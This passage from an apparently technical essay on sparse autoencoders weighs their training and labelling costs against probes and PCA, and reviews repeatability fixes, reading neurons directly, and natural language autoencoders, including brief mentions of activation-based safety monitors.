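Let $F$ be the one-time cost of an SAE, $p$ the cost of answering one question with an ordinary probe, and $s$ the cost of answering it with the SAE. The SAE pays for itself after

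$$N=\frac{F}{p-s}$$

questions, provided that $s$ is smaller than $p$. In the probing experiments it was not. An SAE probe needs the same labelled prompts and the same runs of the language model, and then the encoding on top. No number of questions would recover the cost of training, and the SAE probes were not more accurate either.

An SAE can save computation only if it lets a researcher skip the labelled prompts. In the best case, the researcher searches the descriptions of the latents, finds one that fits and uses it straight away. Then $s$ is practically zero and the researcher saves $5.3\times10^{14}$ operations per question. The table gives the break-even points for this case.

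| What someone pays for | Operations | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|
| All of Gemma Scope | $6\times10^{22}$ | 120 million |
| One small SAE, 4 billion tokens | $2.3\times10^{19}$ | 42,000 |
| One small SAE, sharing activations with 77 others | $2.1\times10^{18}$ | 3,900 |
| One small SAE, 5 million tokens | $2.8\times10^{16}$ | 53 |
| An SAE that somebody else trained | 0 | 1 |

The third row shows why it makes sense to train SAEs as a suite. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with three places in each, and a single run of the model produces activations for all 78. Each SAE's share of the compute for that run is smaller than the compute needed to train the SAE. But training a suite only saves compute if people use the other 77 SAEs too.

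Gemma Scope would have to replace probes on about 120 million questions to save as much computation as its training used, and nobody will ask that many about two or three small models. This hardly matters to anyone outside DeepMind, who can download the small SAE and start at the last row of the table. DeepMind had to handle about 37 terabytes of activations to train that SAE, but its weights take up only about 0.3 gigabytes.

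Whether an SAE saves money depends more on the price of labels than on the price of computation. Suppose, for illustration, that an A100 rents for $2 an hour and each label costs one cent. The small SAE then costs $150 to train, and the 1,024 labels for one question cost about $10. If SAEs removed the need for those labels, the small one would break even after 15 questions and all of Gemma Scope after about 41,000. With expert labels at a dollar each, the small SAE would pay for itself on the first question.

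These calculations assume that users can trust the automatic descriptions. The AxBench results suggested that fewer than half of these descriptions fitted their latents, so a careful user would still label some texts to check each choice. This takes less work than labelling a training set, but it reduces the saving.

Having a language model describe the latents adds to the cost. For HypotheSAEs, Movva and colleagues paid OpenAI the equivalent of 0.75 to 6.5 cents per latent, depending on whether the model also tested its descriptions. At those rates, describing all 16,384 latents of the small SAE would cost between $120 and $1,060, from about as much as training it to several times more. Describing Gemma Scope's 30 million latents would cost between $225,000 and $1.9 million. These are rough extrapolations, since the charges probably cover more than describing latents and HypotheSAEs used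 a different kind of text.

A researcher with labels or an outcome can avoid nearly all of this expense by selecting latents first and describing only those, as HypotheSAEs does. Someone who wants to search a dictionary by description needs every latent described in advance. Neuronpedia already publishes such descriptions for Gemma Scope, so users of that suite don't have to generate their own.

### Better reconstruction than principal components

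An SAE reconstructs activations much better than PCA with the same number of active coefficients. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) compared TopK SAEs with 64 active latents to two kinds of PCA. Fixed PCA uses the same 64 directions for every token. Adaptive PCA picks the 64 components with the largest values for each token.

The scores exclude the first principal component. In many language models, a few enormous values make this component account for most of the variance, so any SAE that reconstructs it well looks good. It accounts for 78% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B and 99.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The Qwen SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left a third of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

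The table gives the percentage of the variance outside the first component that each method left unexplained.

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54 | 36 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52 | 43 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 59 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59 | 47 | 32 |

Adaptive PCA lets us separate two advantages of an SAE. On Gemma, choosing different directions for each token reduced the unexplained share by about 10 points, and learning the directions instead of using the principal components reduced it by another 22. The SAE could choose from 9,216 directions and adaptive PCA from about 2,300, but the SAE had to use some of its 64 latents for the first component, and the PCA methods did not.

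These SAEs took far less computation to train than Gemma Scope's. Delisle and Tan trained on 5 million activations from Wikipedia text, going over them about 16 times. For Gemma 2 2B, this took about $5\times10^{16}$ operations, including those used to run the language model, or roughly one five-hundredth of the computation for the small SAE above. PCA took about a ninth as many operations as training these SAEs, because it needed activations from only a million tokens and very little further computation.

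The SAE's reconstruction loses some information the model uses. Replacing the real activation with the reconstruction in Gemma 2 2B lowered the probability of the correct next token by about 8.5% on a typical prediction. The random controls also showed that good reconstruction is weak evidence that the directions mean anything.

### What more training data changes

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) asked how many tokens an SAE needs. They trained four SAE designs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from three language models, and compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million.

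The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Loss recovered is 1 if the language model predicts text as well from the SAE's reconstruction as from the real activation, and 0 if it predicts as badly as when the activation is set to zero. The first two scores are for the version with 16,384 latents, about 80 of them active. In the last column, a latent counts as matched only if its encoder and decoder directions both pair it with the same latent in the reference, with cosine similarities above 0.7.

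| Activations | Loss recovered | Probe accuracy, one latent | Latents matched to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.732 | 2% |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.787 | 17% |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.729 | 29% |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.765 | – |

A hundred times as much data raised loss recovered by less than a point, although this removed over a third of the remaining shortfall. Probe accuracy showed no trend, and automatic interpretability scores and the results of several tests that edit the model's activations fluctuated without a consistent gain. Only the matching improved steadily, and it also rose for ReLU SAEs, from 28% at 5 million activations to 47% at 50 million.

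The right amount of training data depends on what the SAE is for. Someone who wants latents as inputs to a classifier could train on 5 million tokens and lose little, but there is reason to use more when reporting that a language model has a latent for some concept and expecting others to find it too.

It is hard to say how good 29% is without comparing two reference dictionaries trained on 500 million activations from different random starts. If those matched each other on only 35% of latents, 50 million activations would be nearly enough. The figures may also be too high, because the two runs compared seem to have started from the same random weights, and runs from different starts would probably match less. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the matching latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights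 were different.

The experiment itself didn't save much computation, because the language model processed the full stream of text and the program then discarded 90 to 99% of the activations. To save more, a user would also have to stop the language model early, which is the assumption behind the 5-million-token row in the break-even table.

### Cheaper ways to train and encode

Spending money on more tokens may improve repeatability less than a small change to the method would. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the language model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

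They trace this to the dominant first component. A TopK SAE can rebuild it with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other parts cancel. Countless combinations of several latents all give the same loss, so each run ends up with a different one.

One remedy is to subtract the first component before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% and required one extra number per token. It also reduced the reconstruction error outside the first component, by a third in Qwen. Another remedy is to restore the L1 penalty, used in the 1996 LASSO, which TopK designs had dropped. Its benefit here has little to do with sparsity. A partly aligned latent needs a larger value to make the same contribution, so penalising size favours the direct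 solution. In GPT-2, recurrence rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or error.

Neither remedy makes the whole dictionary repeatable. With the first component removed, between 44% and 68% of all latents recurred. Gemma 2 was much less affected, since 87–92% of its top latents recurred without any correction.

Reusing SAEs also saves computation. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B disturbed the chat version's predictions almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat version itself, so a second full training run is often unnecessary. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues made the chat SAEs by further training the base ones.

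They also trained dictionaries that span several layers. The computation grows with the square of the number of layers if the program processes every latent, but roughly linearly if it skips the latents that are zero. Starting from trained single-layer SAEs shortened the training further. Simply joining these SAEs produced many duplicate latents, because neighbouring layers often represent the same concept. To avoid this, the program excludes the most similar latents in later layers as it selects earlier ones.

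Encoders could use more computation, which might get around the limits that O'Neill and colleagues proved for the usual design. An encoder with 16,384 latents that used ten times the usual computation would still add only 15% to the computation needed to run Gemma 2 2B. If it found better codes, anyone who has to run the language model anyway would get them for little extra computation.

### Reading neurons without a dictionary

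The simplest way to save the computation an SAE requires is to work without one, and Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has argued that researchers can do this by studying a network's own neurons directly. These neurons are the hidden units inside a layer's feed-forward block (MLP). Most of the experiments so far instead used the coordinates of the activation that passes from layer to layer as their raw variables.

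Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the evidence for superposition. The best-known example was an image model in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata, who helped discover that circuit, now says that nothing later in the network reads the combination back out. On this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things developed from detecting one thing. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

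In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's strong positive and strong negative values separately, and that another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, an automated OpenAI study that Cammarata had started found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new figures depend on how one distinguishes one job from two, as Cammarata acknowledges, and on how many weak activations one counts.

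*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations on each run of the model raised its loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a description, another model could distinguish text that makes the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write new text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

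If this holds up, it strengthens the case for classical feature selection. A filter could rank the neurons for any labelled outcome, giving the analyst a list of readable variables without training or storing a dictionary. Neurons are part of the model, so there would be no reconstruction error either. The analyst would still have to pay for labelling the neurons, and an agent that runs experiments on each neuron probably costs more than a language model that reads a few examples.

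But these results don't show that the concept an analyst cares about has a neuron of its own, which a selector needs. Harmful intent, for example, could be spread over hundreds of neurons that are each easy to describe. Telling active text from random text is also an easy test. A description such as "mentions Colorado" would pass it even if the neuron also responded to other western states. AxBench's harder negatives guard against this.

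### Putting activations into words

Anthropic has instead used more computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sparse code with a written description. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A second copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from, produces an estimate of the original activation from that text.

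Training rewards the verbalizer for text that allows a good reconstruction. Starting from plain copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both halves on summaries of the source text written by another Claude model. The system then explained 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. That figure isn't comparable with the SAE results above, because the researchers first scaled every activation to the same length.

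Most of the computation happens during use. Generating a 200-token description of an activation takes 200 steps of a full language model. For a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with 16,384 latents encodes the same activation with 1.5% of the computation of one step, so the description takes over 13,000 times as much. That is too much for scanning billions of tokens but practical for examining a few suspicious conversations. The descriptions need no separate labelling and aren't limited to a fixed list of concepts.

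An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. A probe for that representation would have found the same thing, but only if someone had thought to train one.

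The descriptions also contain false statements. For example, the verbalizer may name a king who does not appear in the given text about a historical dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They check their conclusions with independent methods.

Anthropic's plans have moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations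 into text, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and several colleagues report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly and measure. Less than three weeks after that paper came out, the team released Gemma Scope 2. In the technical report, McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about inventing new kinds of SAE than about using SAEs to debug strange behaviour in models. They still list finding tasks on which SAEs can be tested against simple baselines as an open problem.
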